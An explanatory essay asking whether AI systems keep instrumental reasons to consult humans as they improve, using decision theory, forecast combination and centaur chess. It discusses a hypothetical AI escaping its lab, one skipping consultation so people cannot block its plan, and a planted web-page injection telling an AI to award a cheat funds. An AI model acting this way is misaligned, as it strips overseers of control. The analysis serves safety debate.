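# Do instrumental reasons to keep humans in the loop fade as AI improves?

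## The claim and the argument behind it

Some people expect advanced AI systems to keep consulting humans long after the systems outperform them at most tasks. They think human input will stay informative, so a system would do worse without it, whatever its goals. The idea matters for AI safety because it would give humans a lasting place in important decisions even if nobody ever learned to make an AI care about humans. Its obvious weakness is that this reason for consulting humans could fade as the systems improve.

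A hospital AI that diagnoses more accurately than the doctor it works with can still benefit from asking for the doctor's opinion. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of 100 patients the AI gets 90 right and the doctor 80. The doctor watched the patients walk in and may be right about some of the ten the AI gets wrong. If the AI can tell from the doctor's answer when to change its own, it will get more than 90 right. But if the doctor misdiagnoses those same ten patients and ten others, the answer adds nothing. Asking also takes the doctor's time, delays the decision, and sometimes leads the AI to abandon a correct diagnosis because the doctor disagreed.

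Now suppose the next version gets 99 right. The doctor can then help at most one patient in 100, but consulting the doctor takes as much time as before. Or suppose the hospital puts a camera in the corridor, so that the AI can observe how patients walk without asking the doctor. Either change could end the AI's reason to ask, but neither has to. If the disease is deadly, helping one patient in 100 may justify a great deal of a doctor's time.

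### Reasons and roles

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal, and it lapses when a better means appears. A final reason is a reason to do something for its own sake. If the hospital AI asks because the answers improve its diagnoses, its reason is instrumental and the camera may remove it. Its reason is final if it asks because it cares that doctors and patients have a part in the decision, and the camera does not remove that reason.

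We can't assume that an AI system will come to value keeping humans in the loop as an end in itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal, so a system does not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. But many different final goals call for the same instrumental goals, such as self-improvement and self-preservation. An instrumental argument for consulting humans is therefore appealing because it would apply even to systems whose final goals are unknown or bad.

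Usefulness here means informational worth, which is how much a person's input improves a decision by telling the decider something it did not know. People can also be useful in other ways. *Wanted*, a forum post that collects "They Will Need Us" arguments, cites Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines will need humans to help them reproduce. It distinguishes such arguments from the economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. Butler's argument is about labour, so it would no longer hold if factories were sufficiently automated. The informational argument is harder to dismiss because it isn't obvious what kind of machine would make human knowledge unnecessary.

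A person can be "in the loop" as an adviser, a judge or a veto holder. An adviser supplies information or an opinion, which the AI may use or ignore. A judge rates what the AI has produced, and the rating matters only as far as the AI acts on it or learns from it. A veto holder can stop the action. In the hospital, a doctor who mentions that a cough began before the patient started the new drug is advising. The same doctor is judging when grading last week's AI reports, and holds a veto if the pharmacy will release nothing without a doctor's signature. A person's power in these roles does not depend on how much they know, so a veto holder with no useful information can stop an action that a well-informed adviser can only argue against.

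Technology companies tend to use "human in the loop" for several different roles. In *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, Axios found the phrase applied to people who prompt an assistant, people who check the finished work, and people who take over from an agent at key moments, as users of OpenAI's early web agent Operator did to enter passwords and payment details. Axios also warned that the promise to keep humans in the loop could prove temporary as the gap between human and machine ability narrows.

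### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the case for lasting human value runs as follows.

1. Accurate beliefs serve almost any goal.
2. Humans hold information that the AI lacks, or make different mistakes from it.
3. Humans are the cheapest source of that information.
4. To obtain it, the AI must keep humans consulted, free and in possession of some authority.

Proponents conclude from four premises that a capable AI will keep humans in the loop, but they seldom state all four. They mostly argue that humans are hard to predict, and say much less about price or authority.

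The premise about accurate beliefs is the most secure. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), drawing on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, lists gathering more information about the world among the incentives an AI would have almost regardless of its final goals. The forum essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* applies this to the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Such an AI might meet a rival that is filling the universe with screwdrivers. Any pattern it had learned from human civilisation could help in that contest, so destroying humanity would destroy its own training data.

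But this only supports gathering information that is worth the resources it takes, which is much less than all of it. A commenter on another forum post, *AI Needs Us?*, pointed out that an AI bent on maximal learning would also have to build ever larger computers to work out more digits of pi, and could use the atoms in humans to build them. The poster replied that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would prefer complex subjects like humanity to simple ones like pi. That reply assumes the AI prefers complexity, but the argument was supposed to work without assuming any particular preference.

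*AI Needs Us?* gives a mathematical argument for the premise that humans hold information the AI lacks. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a human life has no description much shorter than itself, then no model of people can be both compact and complete, and the only way to find out what they will do is to let them do it. Chaos makes prediction even harder. Predicting just the ninth collision on a billiard table requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside it. The blogger damianreloaded101 (2026), in *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, adds that data a system generates from its own model cannot surprise it the way human behaviour can, so people would show it where its model fails.

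Unpredictability alone does not support the premise, which requires information that would improve the AI's decisions. A dice roll is unpredictable, but it doesn't help with a diagnosis. The exact course of a doctor's thoughts may likewise be impossible to compress and still have no bearing on any patient.

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Andréa Morris (2025) argues from conscious experience instead. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary learns every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room, and still learns something new when she first sees a blue sky. Morris argues that even if an AI had such experience, it could not check from outside whether its version preserved whatever insight the human version carries, and that a rational system facing an unrecoverable loss of unknown size would keep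 the human version. The argument has some force as a case for precaution, but precautions use resources, and a loss of unknown size might be very small. Morris does not explain why this unknown should outweigh the others competing for the same resources.

The second half of the premise, that humans make different mistakes, may be the more practical one. *AI needs people, so it won't be like Terminator movie* starts from a program meant to divide money among scientists according to an AI's verdict on their work. A cheat can plant text on a web page instructing the AI to award the cheat 99 per cent. If the trick works once in a thousand attempts, at least one of ten thousand attempts will almost surely succeed. Appealing to a second AI helps little if it learned from the same internet and falls for the same text. The post concludes that AIs will need people as judges because people have had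 different upbringings. The argument depends on error correlation, the extent to which two judges tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. A human who is less accurate than the AI on average can still be worth asking if the human tends to make mistakes on different cases.

None of this helps humans if something else can supply the same information with fewer resources, and the premise that nothing can is the least well defended. One contributor to *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* compares humans to bees, which people have an incentive to look after because their pollination "is not trivial to replace". That is true of bees now, but whether it will be true of human advisers is the point in dispute. *AI needs people* considers a substitute, robots raised one by one like children so that each turns out different, and rejects it because training currently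 takes a supercluster, but that expense could fall. damianreloaded101 concedes that an AI might no longer need real people if it could simulate them with complete fidelity using negligible resources. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks and probably the best-known scientist to argue along these lines, went further in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He expected AIs' fascination with humans to last only "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", and thought that in the long run they would be much more interested in one another.

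The last premise, about consultation, freedom and authority, matters most for safety, and its parts need separate support. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* defends freedom on the grounds that an AI that meddled with human society would spoil its own data, much as a language model suffers from training on text that earlier models wrote. But the essay describes an AI that escapes its laboratory, stays silent, spreads through space and leaves an observer behind, perhaps without humans ever finding out. Those humans are free, but they don't advise the AI or judge its actions, and they can't veto them.

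Morris comes closer to justifying consultation by arguing that coercion would wreck the conditions people need to produce knowledge. That may be true for some kinds of knowledge, but it supports treating human advisers well, not giving them authority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a model in which an AI can either act on its own estimate or let a human decide. If the human sometimes chooses badly and the AI has no uncertainty about what the human wants, deferring is never the AI's best option. A human veto therefore depends on the AI being uncertain about what humans want, and humans' knowledge of useful facts about the world is not enough to secure one.

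Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, accepts one half of the argument without the other. He expects AI to keep humans for what it can learn from watching them, but to leave them little say. In *Elon Musk*, a 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would not eliminate humanity, because it would then "lose the information associated with humanity". He also said that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that companies run purely by AI and robots will far outperform any "that have people in the loop".

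### The opposing view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the question *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superintelligence. They answer no, because happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They think chess and medicine already show this, since a human working with an AI now plays chess worse than the AI alone, and doctors with AI often diagnose worse than the AI alone. They also reject the suggestion that humans would be useful for their diverse perspectives, because a superintelligence could design a wider range of minds itself.

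*Taking the AI's Perspective* examines Schmidhuber's proposal to build AIs whose single goal is to find simple explanations for what they observe. It asks how such an AI could get more of what it wants with fewer resources. Schmidhuber thought these AIs would value humans as makers of science and art. At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky objected that the AI could instead build devices that turn a short seed number into complicated-looking output and then reveal the seed. Each device would produce puzzles with simple explanations millions of times faster than any human conversation could.

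This objection looks decisive against Schmidhuber, but it does not apply directly to the four premises. Schmidhuber's AI seeks explanations for their own sake, so even worthless ones count in full. The hospital AI seeks information in order to diagnose correctly, and a machine that reveals seed numbers provides no information about anyone's lungs. The objection's method of comparing humans with every alternative still applies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly responds to Musk's remark that humans are more interesting than rocks by objecting that the AI would not be choosing between humans and rocks.

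Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that holds even if humans are the best source of something. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they note that hens are still the cheapest way to make eggs, and that this has not been good for hens. Farmers confined them and bred them for output. Where conditions improved, it was because somebody with power cared about the birds directly. This counts heavily against inferring that humans would be free because they are useful. The analogy is weaker if Morris is right that coerced people stop producing the knowledge in question, since confined hens still lay eggs.

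Much of the disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly describing a superintelligence, and someone could accept everything they write about it and still expect doctors to add something for years. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*, a study of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and traced the disagreements mostly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and less to values.

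### Whose reason?

The debate often mixes an AI's reasons for consulting humans with humans' reasons for keeping themselves involved. The executives who spoke to Axios did not separate the two. George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that the bank uses human checkers because the technology is probabilistic. That reason concerns the quality of the output, and it no longer applies if the checkers come to make more errors than they catch. Fay Kallel of Intuit Mailchimp said that human involvement keeps AI decisions in line with human judgement, ethics and goals. That gives people a reason to want a say whether or not they are better than the AI at the task.

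People may also have reason to stay involved for its own sake. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate people for losing the ability to decide how they live, and recalls the old defence of slavery that a contented slave doesn't need freedom. On this view, a patient can reasonably insist on making the final decision about treatment while admitting that the AI knows more about medicine.

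A human's reason for keeping people in the loop influences the AI only if the AI cares about people, or if people can enforce their involvement by law or through control of the machines. As AI improves, its own reasons to involve humans can weaken while humans' reasons to stay involved grow stronger. For example, the better a hospital system gets, the less it gains from asking a doctor. But if nobody is sure what the system is aiming at, the same improvement makes a human veto more valuable to patients, because a more capable system with the wrong aim can do more damage.

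## When a second opinion adds information

How quickly an AI's own reasons for asking weaken depends on how much the answers improve its decisions. Decision theory has an exact measure of this. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after seeing a signal, minus the expected result of deciding without it:

value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[u(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

The eₖ are the possible answers, P(eₖ) is the chance of each, and E[u(a)] is the expected result of taking action a. Someone who hears the answer before deciding can choose a different action for each eₖ, rather than having to choose one action for all of them.

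Suppose the hospital AI must treat a patient or send the patient home (the numbers are again invented). Treating an ill patient scores 100 points and sending one home scores 0. Sending a healthy patient home scores 100, and treating one scores 80 because of side effects. The AI estimates a 10 per cent chance of illness, so treating would score 82 on average and sending the patient home 90. The doctor recognises 80 per cent of ill patients but also calls 20 per cent of healthy ones ill. Out of 100 such patients, the doctor will flag 8 of the 10 who are ill and 18 of the 90 who are healthy. If the AI treats everyone the doctor flags, it gains 100 points on each of the 8 and loses 20 on each of the 18. The net gain is 440 points, or 4.4 per patient, so the AI should ask as long as asking lowers the score by less than that.

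Now suppose a better AI has more data on a patient and puts the chance of illness at 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 such patients, the doctor will flag 8 ill ones and 198 healthy ones. Treating everyone flagged would gain 800 points and lose 3,960, so the AI sends all the patients home whatever the doctor thinks. Asking the doctor now has no value, even though the doctor is as good as before. With these scores, the doctor's answer can change the decision only when the AI's own probability lies between about 5 and 44 per cent, and a more accurate AI leaves fewer patients in that range.

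### Free information and the ideal reasoner

For an ideal reasoner, the value of information can be zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had illustrated the same puzzle in 1931 with a card lying face down. The card has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king) if it was drawn from an ordinary pack. If its back has a mark, and only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1 in 5. Both figures are correct given the evidence behind them, but the one that uses the mark seems the better guide to a bet.

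Good answered that the extra evidence leads to better decisions on average. His proof uses the fact that a sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. Informally, someone who hears the answer can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so hearing it can't lower their expected result. The expected result rises unless one action would be best whatever the answer. Torsell finds versions of the argument in Hosiasson's paper, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

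The theorem assumes that the reasoner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the action with the highest expected result. It also assumes that the information takes no money, time or effort to get, and that asking doesn't change the chances that the available actions will succeed. The last condition can fail for an AI with bad goals. If people would block its plan once they heard of it, asking them about the plan lowers its chance of success, so the theorem gives the AI no reason to ask.

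### When the answer adds nothing

Good's theorem concerns one decision at a time. The statistician David Blackwell found when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) took from earlier work the idea that one experiment is more informative than another if it allows every level of risk that the other allows, however losses are measured. Equivalently, someone with the result of the more informative experiment could simulate the other's result by adding random noise, without observing anything more. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

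A doctor who reads the AI's report and repeats it with occasional slips gives the AI a garbled copy of its own report, so the AI learns nothing about the patient by asking, whatever the disease or the stakes. But in most pairs of signals, neither is a garbled copy of the other, and which one is more useful can depend on the decision. A doctor who almost never misses meningitis but raises many false alarms might be a better guide than the AI for one decision and a worse guide for another, even if the AI makes fewer errors overall.

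A doctor whose signal ranks below the AI's can still add information. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the AI is right about 90 per cent of them and the doctor about 80 per cent, with each equally accurate on ill and healthy patients. The AI could match the doctor's accuracy exactly by reversing one in eight of its answers at random, so the doctor's signal is worse in Blackwell's sense. But the real doctor examines patients instead of reversing the AI's answers. If the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's, a disagreement should lower the AI's confidence in its diagnosis from 90 to 69 per cent. If two independent doctors both disagree, its confidence should fall to 36 per cent, and it should switch to their diagnosis.

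*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) describes each signal by its correlation with other signals as well as with the truth. It shows that one signal is more valuable than another, whatever else the decision-maker can see, exactly when each reading of the first either reveals the truth or determines the reading of the second. An AI that can predict a doctor's answer perfectly therefore has no informational reason to ask for it. The argument from human unpredictability is sound on this point, but the part of the answer that the AI can't predict may still be noise.

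### How much weight a human estimate deserves

Many judgements are numbers, and for those the weight on a human's estimate has a simple formula. Suppose the AI and a surgeon each estimate how many minutes an operation will take. Neither is biased towards long or short estimates. The AI's errors have spread (standard deviation) σ_A, the surgeon's have spread σ_H, and ρ is their error correlation. If the combined estimate puts weight w on the surgeon and 1 − w on the AI, its squared error averages

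w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

The formula goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) examines when the weight turns negative. The denominator is positive unless the two sets of errors are identical, so the sign depends on the numerator, and the surgeon gets positive weight only if ρ is below σ_A/σ_H. As the AI improves, σ_A/σ_H falls, so a correlation that once allowed the surgeon positive weight can become too high.

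The table keeps the surgeon's error spread at 10 minutes and lets the AI improve.

| AI's error spread (minutes) | Weight on surgeon, ρ = 0.3 | Combined spread, ρ = 0.3 | Weight on surgeon, ρ = 0 | Combined spread, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 8.06 | 0.50 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 4.89 | 0.20 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.08 | 2.87 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the surgeon's estimate shrinks as the AI improves but never reaches zero, so the estimate always helps a little. The benefit falls much faster than the weight does. When the AI's spread is 10 minutes, the surgeon's estimate reduces the average squared error by 50. When the spread is 2 minutes, the reduction is only about 0.15, which is smaller by a factor of about 325. If asking is worthwhile only when it reduces the average squared error by at least 1, the AI should stop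 asking once its own spread falls below about 3.2 minutes, even though the surgeon still has information that the AI lacks.

With a correlation of 0.3, the weight reaches zero when the AI's spread is 3. Radchenko and colleagues explain this case with an example in which one forecast is just the other with unrelated noise added. The noisier forecast is a garbled copy in Blackwell's sense, and its best weight is zero.

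When the AI's spread is below 3, the surgeon's estimate gets a negative weight, which moves the combined estimate away from the surgeon's. Suppose the AI's spread is 2 and it estimates 60 minutes while the surgeon estimates 70. The best combined estimate is about 59.8, only slightly further from the surgeon's than the AI's own. Because their errors tend to go the same way and the surgeon's are much larger, a high estimate from the surgeon suggests that the AI's is a little high too. The surgeon's estimate still helps to correct the AI's, but a surgeon who argues for a longer slot gets a shorter one. Someone's opinion can therefore be informative without influencing the decision in the way people usually expect when they are consulted.

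The table holds the correlation fixed as the AI improves, but it may not stay fixed. Suppose an AI eventually takes account of everything anyone could know before an operation, so that its remaining errors come only from complications that nobody could foresee. The surgeon's estimate misses those complications too, and also has errors of its own. The correlation is then exactly σ_A/σ_H, and the surgeon's estimate gets zero weight. But if the surgeon knows something that the AI can't observe, such as a plan to let a trainee do the stitching, the correlation can stay low enough for the surgeon's estimate to help. Whether it helps therefore depends on where the AI's remaining errors come from, which we can't tell from the AI's accuracy alone.

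In practice, deciders also have to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past cases. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights become very unstable when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, because a small error in the inputs can then change the weights greatly. Forecasters usually steady the combination by replacing negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues did better by tuning the cut-off instead of fixing it at zero. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, this improved on a plain average by more than 10 per cent for inflation and more than 20 per cent for unemployment. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that supposedly optimal weights often perform poorly on new data, and that correcting for patterns in the errors over time makes them competitive. An AI with a short record of a particular surgeon's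 estimates may therefore be unable to determine whether to adjust its own estimate in response to the surgeon's, or even in which direction.

### The broken leg

A single weight can also mislead when a usually weak judge knows one decisive fact. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* (1958). A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula, even if it usually predicts the professor's evenings better than any acquaintance does.

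The weighting formula works badly in this case. Suppose a neighbour guesses every Friday whether the professor will go out, and is usually wrong. That record would justify giving the neighbour's guess almost no weight, but applying that weight on the night of the accident would be absurd. The value-of-information formula works better because it has a separate term for each possible answer. "The professor has a broken leg" is one of the eₖ, and although its probability is very low, hearing it completely changes the best prediction.

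A second opinion can also matter when the AI is already confident, if it adds strong enough evidence. In the treatment example, the doctor's flag multiplied the odds of illness by only four, so it could not change the decision for a patient the AI rated 99 per cent likely to be healthy. A fact that multiplied the odds by ten thousand would change it. Such facts may be too rare to affect average accuracy much, so high accuracy on ordinary cases does not show that people have nothing left to contribute.

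Such cases are rare, though, so asking routinely is wasteful. If the professor breaks a leg on one Friday in 1,000, asking the neighbour every week produces 999 answers of little use. Asking only when the formula is unsure doesn't help, because the formula gives the same 90 per cent on the night of the accident as on any other. It would take less effort to let the neighbour phone when something happens. This supports leaving people free to volunteer what they notice, and perhaps giving them an incentive to do so. It doesn't support giving the neighbour control over the prediction, since the neighbour only has to pass on the fact. If the AI can read hospital admissions, it may not need the neighbour at all.

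People may also think they see broken legs where there are none. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself, which is usually not true of a clinician's feeling that a patient is an exception to the rule. Meehl's 1954 review covered about 20 comparisons between statistical formulas and informal clinical judgement, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. If decisive exceptions were common and clinicians could reliably recognise them, clinicians should have done better in some of those comparisons. This is only indirect evidence about broken legs, because a clinician who sees only the formula's inputs cannot notice one.

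### Who holds the decision

Experiments often find that people with AI do worse than the AI alone, even though the team has both the AI's information and the person's. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about an ideal reasoner who receives information and then decides. In many teams, the AI gives its answer to a person, who makes the decision and may weigh the two opinions badly.

In the earlier example, the AI gets 90 patients in 100 right and the doctor gets 80. If there are only two possible diagnoses and their mistakes are independent, then on average both will diagnose 72 patients correctly and both will misdiagnose 2. They will disagree on the other 26, and the AI will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would get 98 patients right. But if the doctor makes the final decision and overrides the AI in half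 of the disagreements, chosen at random, the team will get 85. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, even though the team has both diagnoses for every patient.

To improve on the AI, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the cases where the doctor overrides it. The doctor is right in only 31 per cent of all disagreements, so the doctor has to recognise those where the doctor is more likely to be right than the AI.

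The surgeon's estimates show how a good habit can become harmful as the AI improves. Suppose the surgeon always averages their estimate with the AI's. When both have a spread of 10, this is the best possible rule. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging gives a spread of 6.2 when the AI's spread is 5, and 5.4 when it is 2. Both are worse than using the AI alone. The surgeon is as skilled as before but still gives the new AI the weight that suited the old one.

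A person who makes the final decision can still do well with enough guidance about when to trust the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models someone who sees the AI's answer with a confidence score and chooses between that answer and their own. The best rule is to follow the AI whenever its confidence is above the point at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right. The benefit of this rule depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which the paper calls metacognitive sensitivity.

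Their formula shows roughly how large the effect is for a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. If a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 76 per cent of the time, the best rule makes the team right about 91 per cent of the time. If that figure is 92 per cent, the team is right about 94 per cent of the time. At the same 92 per cent, even an AI that is right only 85 per cent of the time brings the team to between 92 and 93 per cent, so a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones.

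Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. People decided better when the AI's confidence was more informative, and in some cases a less accurate AI helped more. But the calculations assume that people know their own accuracy and use the right switching point. In the model, someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so involving them has zero value at best.

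For an AI whose only goal is accurate decisions, the obvious arrangement is to ask for the person's answer but make the decision itself, giving that answer whatever weight the person's track record supports, including none. A real AI isn't an ideal reasoner either, and it may drop a correct diagnosis under pressure from a confident doctor. Giving the doctor a veto wouldn't fix that problem, but better calibration would.

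Some knowledge is hard to pass on. A surgeon may feel that tissue is about to tear but lack the time or the words to describe the feeling. An AI can then use what the surgeon knows only by letting the surgeon decide when to stop cutting. This is an informational reason to give someone authority, separate from uncertainty about what people want. It applies only to decisions in which the knowledge matters and can't be passed on. It disappears if a sensor on the scalpel can measure the tension the surgeon feels.

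## How the human contribution to computer-assisted chess declined

Chess has the longest record of what a person can add to a machine as the machine improves. Since 1998, people have played serious games in which each player may consult an engine, a program that searches possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Players call the human and the engine together a centaur. The human chooses every move, like a doctor who makes the final decision after seeing an AI's diagnosis.

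Garry Kasparov, then world champion, proposed computer-assisted chess after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he drew a six-game match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the engines may have offset much of the difference in skill between them, though six games are too few to be sure.

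"Freestyle" tournaments then removed most restrictions. A team could include any number of people and engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments, the PAL/CSS events, between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters entered the first one, but ZackS, a team of American amateurs skilled at running chess software, won it. Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and could even beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

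The later winners partly support this. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won twice. But Zorchamp, an entry listed under the name of the chess machine Hydra, won the second event. If Kasparov was right, the best teams mostly contributed a method for using engines, and programmers can build a good method into the next engine.

### What people added

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a person could improve on a chess engine: steering the search away from unpromising moves, noticing where several engines disagreed and making them all analyze that position further, deciding which moves deserved more time, and finding out which openings the opposing engine had stored and preparing a trap. Cowen put most weight on comparing engines.

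In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the world correspondence championship in 2022, gives an example of steering the search. In a 2017 tournament he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with the help of a bishop move that engines had long rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. Four moves later, White can sacrifice the bishop next to Black's king and win by force. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice. Engines kept rejecting the initial bishop move for days, but when he entered the position after the sacrifice, they confirmed that White was winning.

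The engines could recognise the winning position but hadn't searched far enough in that direction to reach it. Edwards told them where to look. His suggestion, like the news of the professor's broken leg, was fairly easy to verify, so an engine could benefit from it even if no person controlled the moves.

### Were centaurs better than engines alone?

The fullest comparison is Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). Regan, a computer scientist, used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse games by freestyle teams and by engines playing alone. His main comparison covered 850 freestyle performances and 849 engine performances from 2005 to 2008, each at least 100 moves long. Of the engine performances, 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a testing group.

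He measured quality in three ways:

- how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish
- the average error per move, as scored by Stockfish
- the same error, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was, since people make larger errors in lopsided positions

Freestyle teams supplied half the performances, so they should have taken about half the top places if they were no better than engines. When performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, the teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took slightly less than half the top places on both measures of error.

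It isn't clear which result to believe. Matching may favour teams that consult several engines, because a move that several engines recommend is more likely to be Stockfish's choice too. The error measures may be unfair to the teams, because the engines that did best on them had more time. Those engines came from the CEGT matches, where each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

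The play was also stronger than the analysis used to judge it. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. Regan argues that it could still detect differences in overall quality, just as a net can be used to compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most particles slip through. That seems reasonable for averages over many games, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular human override was a mistake.

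*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) states without qualification that centaurs outperformed the best machines in these tournaments. Regan's figures are compatible with a real advantage for the teams, but they show no advantage on two of the three measures.

### The benefit shrank to slow games

By 2013, whether people could improve on a chess engine's play seemed to depend on how much time they had. Cowen reported that people had long added nothing in games lasting a minute or less. He thought the best human-computer teams had beaten engines at 90 minutes per game in about 2008, but some players on a computer chess forum doubted by 2013 that people still helped at that speed. The same players thought people helped when they had a day for each move.

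The better a chess engine is, the longer a person needs to find a mistake in its analysis. Cowen expected three of the four human contributions he identified to become harder as engines improved. The fourth, comparing engines, might last longer, but a person would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement. They would also find it harder to decide which engine to trust, because newer engines had fewer obvious weaknesses, such as poor play in blocked positions, than older ones. Cowen imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans. For thirteen years they improve on its readings, though this takes them longer each year. After that, they can no longer add anything.

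In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. That same year, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines. One tournament doesn't refute him, but people had come to expect centaurs to beat unaided engines in freestyle chess.

Programs may also be able to take over the job of deciding which engine to trust. In a similar test, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves. A third component chose which program's move to play. The potential gain from choosing well was large, but a selector with chess expertise identified only a small part of it, and more expertise soon stopped helping. A network trained to choose, with no chess expertise, did better.

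This result suggests that human-like play can be better than an engine's in some positions. But no human took part in the team, since one program imitated human moves and another decided when to use them. The human style of play may therefore remain useful even after human players are no longer needed.

### Correspondence chess today

Any remaining human contribution should be easiest to see in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Before engines were strong, these games often had a winner. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship, which ended in 1968, by three points.

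The 32nd final, which ended in 2022, had 17 players and 136 games. Only 17 games had a winner, and 13 of them were lost by one player, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Of the other four wins, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted only one as an ordinary victory. Edwards won the title on a tiebreak after winning two games. One was against the player who forfeited, and in the other his opponent apparently entered the wrong move by accident.

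In the 33rd final, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 games were drawn, and the only ten wins occurred because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The 34th final is still going on. Tani (2026), in the following year's report, records that 54 per cent of its games had finished by then, all as draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many correspondence tournaments.

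In 2023, Edwards gave two accounts of his contribution. In the magazine article, which is optimistic, he writes that his computers were "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves" and that the long-term plans in his games came from him. When he played White, he looked for openings that led to fixed pawn structures and slow manoeuvring, even if the engine scored them as equal (0.00). An engine's score assumes good play by both sides, but Edwards wanted positions in which his opponents, or their engines, might go wrong.

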